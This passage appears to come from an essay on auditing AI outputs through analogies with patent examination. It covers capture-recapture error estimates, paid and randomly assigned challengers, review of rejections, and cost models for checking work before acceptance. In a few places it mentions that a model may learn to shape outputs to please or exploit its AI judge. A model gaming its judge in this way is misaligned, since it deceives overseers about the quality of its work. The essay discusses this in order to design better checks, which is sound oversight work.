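The calculation assumes that the errors the first auditor finds are no easier for the second to find than the rest, which is often false. Suppose there are really 100 errors, 40 of them easy and 60 hard. The first auditor finds 24 easy errors and 6 hard ones, and the second finds 20 easy ones and no hard ones. If they find the easy errors independently, they will have about 12 in common, as before. The estimated total is still 50, although 62 errors remain undiscovered.

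If the auditors' findings had been statistically independent, they would have found about 6 of the same errors, and the estimate would have been correct at 100. In the example, a correlation of only about 0.33 between their results halves the estimate. AI judges that miss the same kinds of error will therefore make the remaining errors look rarer than they are.

Letting the second auditor see the first list also makes the estimate too low, because it increases the overlap. The estimate can also be too high. If one auditor mostly checks calculations and the other mostly citations, their lists will overlap little even if together they include nearly every error. It is safest to treat 50 as a rough estimate and try a third auditor who works in a very different way. If that auditor finds 20 new errors, the estimate of 12 remaining errors was too low.

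### Paid challengers

A developer can also pay outsiders for each fault they find in accepted work. These challengers don't benefit from the work being accepted and may use methods that the judge doesn't, so they are useful for finding work that a model has shaped to please the judge.

Challengers who are paid a prize for finding faults will search the outputs they think are most likely to have them. Suppose a thorough search costs $500 and always finds a fault if there is one. If 2 percent of ordinary-looking outputs are bad, a challenger needs a prize of at least $25,000 to make searching one of them worthwhile. If 20 percent of suspicious-looking outputs are bad, $2,500 is enough. A prize of $5,000 will therefore lead challengers to check suspicious outputs and ignore the others, which may include outputs that a model has learned to make convincing.

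Challengers also have no reason to report searches that find nothing. If they received a small payment for each documented search, the developer would know which outputs have passed a serious test and which have not had one.

### Forced challenge of randomly chosen work

The selection problem disappears if the developer chooses the accepted work at random and pays a challenger to attack it:

1. Draw the sample before anybody looks for signs of trouble.
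2. Give each output to a challenger with a fixed amount of time and the same tools.
3. Pay for the search, with a bonus for every fault that an independent referee confirms.
4. Report the result for every output in the sample, including those where the challenger found nothing.

Planting errors among the outputs would show whether the challengers are really searching and how much they miss. If challengers find no faults in 200 randomly chosen accepted outputs, probably fewer than 1.5 percent of all accepted outputs have a fault they could have found. Faults they couldn't have found may be much more common. The developer should repeat the sampling at several stages of a training run, because the model may learn to exploit the judge later.

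A patent office could do the same with patents. Estimates of the share that are invalid run from 15 to 82 percent. If an office paid for challenges to 300 randomly chosen patents and 90 were found invalid, it would know the share was about 30 percent, give or take 5 points. *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) estimates that 272 fewer PTAB challenges a year would save $123 million, or about $450,000 each. At that price, 300 challenges would cost about $136 million.

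The office would also have to pay for the defence, because most owners of nearly worthless patents wouldn't, and those patents would then be struck down whether or not they were valid. AI developers can mostly avoid this problem because nobody has a legal right at stake in most outputs, but the referee should still hear the case for the output.

### Review of rejections

Every method for finding bad accepted work can make a strict judge look good, so a developer should also sample the rejections. Proving that a rejected output is entirely correct may be very hard. It is easier to start by checking the reason the judge gave. If a person finds that the supposed fault isn't a fault, another judge can reassess the whole output without seeing the first verdict.

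Suppose a judge accepts 6,000 outputs and rejects 4,000. Reviewers check a random sample of 200 rejections and find 30 good outputs, or 15 percent, which implies about 600 false rejections overall. If 3.4 percent of the accepted outputs are bad, there are only about 200 false acceptances, and a more lenient judge may make sense. The case for leniency is much weaker if 10.5 percent are bad, which would mean about 630 false acceptances.

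Reviewing only rejections would be just as one-sided as the patent office's "second pair of eyes" programme, which checked only acceptances.

### Whether to check before or after acceptance

A developer with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on checking work before accepting it and how much to save for checking it afterward. Patent scholars have argued over the same choice for 25 years. Lemley (2001) argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* that the office is right not to find out whether most patents are valid, because finding out would cost more than it is worth. He estimated that at most 2 percent of patents are ever litigated, and that about 5 percent are either litigated or licensed for royalties. Nearly two-thirds lapse early because their owners stop paying the fees. He concluded that it would be cheaper to examine applications lightly and let the courts scrutinize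 the few patents that turn out to matter.

Examiners then had about 18 hours per application. Lemley calculated that doubling this would add $1.52 billion a year to the cost of obtaining patents, including applicants' legal fees. He assumed that the extra time would prevent 10 percent of patents and so save $262 million, or 10 percent of the $2.62 billion spent on litigation and licensing. Even if it eliminated every patent that courts would find invalid (46 percent of those they ruled on), the saving would be $1.21 billion, still less than the added cost.

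Lemley considered several objections. Some companies pay for a licence to a bad patent because fighting it would cost more, but he put the avoidable cost of this at no more than $443 million a year. He doubted that bad patents scare off many competitors, since companies rarely read each other's patents. He accepted that uncertainty about validity does harm, because courts took an average of 8.6 years after the grant to reach a final decision. But longer examinations would also delay all 275,000 applications filed each year.

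Critics questioned whether the right patents would be challenged. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges pointed out that owners often have much more to gain from defending a patent than any one challenger has from attacking it, according to IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004). A company that defeats a patent pays for the lawsuit, while its competitors benefit for free. IPBiz's *Putnam and Tepperman revisit rational ignorance* (2004) reports the objection that bad patents impose costs on companies that do business with each other, and that only better examination can prevent most of these costs. The blog replied that some bad patents, such as those on scientifically impossible inventions, may not harm anybody.

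Frakes and Wasserman returned to Lemley's calculation with data on 3.9 million applications, and reached the opposite conclusion:

| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley (2001) | Frakes and Wasserman (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% (assumed) | 27% |
| Fall in litigation | 10% (assumed) | 44% |
| Annual cost | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Annual savings | $262 million | $904 million |

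They estimate savings of $491 million in litigation, $112 million in PTAB challenges and $301 million in applicants' legal fees. They expect litigation to fall more than the number of patents because owners are more likely to sue over patents from examiners with less time. Applications handled at GS-14 led to 78 percent more assertions in court than those handled at GS-7.

The estimate requires little extrapolation for GS-14 examiners, who decide about 59 percent of applications. They have an average of 16.3 hours for each, and doubling that gives 32.6 hours, not far above the 28.7 hours that GS-7 examiners already have. But the estimate assumes that the differences between grades come from time alone, and supervision also changes with promotion.

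The savings exceed the $660 million cost only if they include the $301 million in legal fees. Without those fees, the savings are $603 million. Frakes and Wasserman obtained the $301 million figure by predicting that more careful examiners would need 0.56 fewer rounds per application. They also compare their results with Lemley's on the more cautious assumption that applicants would save nothing. A critical article, IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’*, notes that they "heavily discount" the figure themselves. The litigation savings are also uncertain and could range from $432 million to $2.3 billion a year, depending on how much money is at stake in a typical case, before discounting for the delay until lawsuits happen.

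A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, calls these the most evidence-based estimates so far and recommends randomised trials of longer examinations. But it questions whether the office could hire enough good examiners, and asks whether $660 million is too little, given that the office spends nearly $3 billion a year on patents. In the IPWatchdog article, the patent attorney Gene Quinn objects that no examination costing $20,000 to $40,000 can prepare a patent for a challenge costing $1 million. That is a good reason not to expect perfection, but more time is justified if it prevents enough bad patents to pay for itself.

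Both calculations mostly leave out harm to the public, such as higher prices and abandoned research. Including it would strengthen the case for more examination, as long as examiners didn't also reject many more good applications. With the newer estimate of 27 percent fewer patents, Lemley's savings on litigation and licensing rise to about $710 million, and the avoidable cost of unwanted licences rises to at most $1.2 billion. Together they could exceed his $1.52 billion cost. On balance, Frakes and Wasserman have the better evidence, but it supports a gradual increase in examination time more clearly than an immediate doubling.

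Lemley's approach also requires that people can bring challenges when they need to, which depends on politics. The patent office received more than 11,000 comments on its October 2025 proposal to change the PTAB's rules, according to IPWatchdog's *Current and Former Lawmakers Lock Horns in Comments on USPTO’s Proposed PTAB* (2025).

### Why perfect courts would still leave bad patents

*Patent Screening, Innovation, and Welfare* (Schankerman and Schuett, 2020) models courts that never make mistakes and finds that many bad patents survive anyway. This suggests that Lemley's approach might not work even if courts were cheap and accurate.

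In the model, a patent is bad if the inventor would have developed the invention without it. The inventor decides whether to pay a fee and apply, and the patent office catches a certain share of bad applications. If the application succeeds, the inventor pays a second fee and offers a competitor a licence. The competitor can accept it or go to court.

Going to court makes sense only if:

chance that the patent is bad × gain from defeating it ≥ cost of the lawsuit

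If a competitor would gain $4 million by overturning a bad patent and the lawsuit costs $1 million, it will sue only if the chance that the patent is bad is at least 25 percent. Once fewer than 25 percent of patents are bad, the remaining bad ones are safe from lawsuits. The owner of a bad patent can also offer a licence so cheap that a lawsuit isn't worthwhile.

Schankerman and Schuett chose the model's parameters to match American data on grants, lawsuits and research. They estimate that 60 percent of applications are bad and that the patent office catches 48 percent of those, so 44 percent of granted patents are bad. Only 17 percent of the bad patents are valuable enough for anyone to consider suing over, and the owners of about two-thirds of these avoid a challenge by offering a cheap licence. As a result, only about 6 percent of bad patents face a possible lawsuit.

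Better examination also discourages bad applications. An inventor with a bad application will file it if:

chance of getting past the examiner × (value of the patent − later fee) > application fee

Suppose the patent is worth $50,000 after the later fee. If the office catches 48 percent of bad applications, filing one is worth $26,000 on average. If it catches 82 percent, the best rate according to the model, filing is worth only $9,000, so an application fee of $10,000 would deter it. In the model, the best combination of examination and fees raises welfare by 3 percent, but the fees are about five times higher than now, and inventors develop 7 percent fewer of the inventions that need a patent. Doubling the resources for each examination, with a more modest rise in fees, would achieve half the gain.

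The model favours charging more at the application stage, because only successful applicants pay later fees. In practice, the office charges applicants less than examination costs. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office’s Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017) reports that an average examination cost about $4,200 in 2016, while a large company paid an examination fee of $1,600. The office made up the difference with fees on granted patents, which gave it a financial reason to grant more. But Schankerman and Schuett find that shifting fees to the application stage would have only a small effect by itself.

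These results depend on simplifications. The main version of the model assumes that examiners never reject a good application, so it understates the harm from being strict. Its definition of a bad patent also differs from the legal one. A later model by Matcham and Schankerman measures how far each claim is from earlier patents. In *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, Matcham reports that about 80 percent of claims were too close at first, but only about 7 percent of granted claims were. Nearly one patent in five still had at least one such claim. Examiners do quite well by that measure, but *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, which presents the model, estimates that imperfect screening costs society $24.7 billion a year.

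### When an AI output's errors can't be undone

Lemley's strongest premise is that most patents never matter. Many AI outputs don't matter either, such as drafts that nobody uses, and checking all of them thoroughly would be wasteful. But the premise doesn't hold when an AI judge provides rewards in training, because every verdict can change the model, or when a developer puts nearly all the accepted code into use.

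The next premise is that somebody with a lot at stake will examine the patents that matter. A company facing a patent lawsuit knows about the patent and can afford lawyers. But a person who relies on a faulty AI-written analysis may never suspect the fault, and if the work is superhuman, may not find anybody who can test it. Paying challengers helps, but Schankerman and Schuett's argument applies to them too. As faults become rarer, searching for them becomes less worthwhile, so the prize has to rise to keep people looking.

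Checking AI outputs also costs less than checking patents. A developer can double a judge's reasoning budget without hiring and training thousands of people, so the main cost in Frakes and Wasserman's calculation is much smaller. This lower cost favours more checking before acceptance, at least for errors that more effort can catch.

The largest difference is that some errors are irreversible. A court can cancel a bad patent, even if years of harm have already happened. Nobody can recall a private document that an AI agent has published, and correcting a reward doesn't retrain the model that learned from it. If the cost of delaying good work is small, checking an output before acceptance is worthwhile when:

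cost of the check < share of outputs that are bad × share of those that the check catches × harm that a later correction can't undo

Suppose each check by the auditor who flagged 12 of 400 outputs costs $2. If 3.4 percent of outputs are bad and the auditor catches 60 percent of them, checking is worthwhile when a bad output does more than about $98 of irreversible harm. If 10.5 percent are bad and the auditor catches 20 percent, the threshold is about $95. The thresholds are nearly equal because the auditor catches about 8 bad outputs in both cases, so the developer can decide whether checking is worthwhile without knowing the true error rate.

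Whether the check is enough depends heavily on the true error rate, because the auditor misses about 5 bad outputs in one case and 34 in the other. If any of the missed outputs could delete the only copy of a database, a developer may do better to keep a backup than to add another check, because a backup makes it possible to correct a mistake that somebody notices later.
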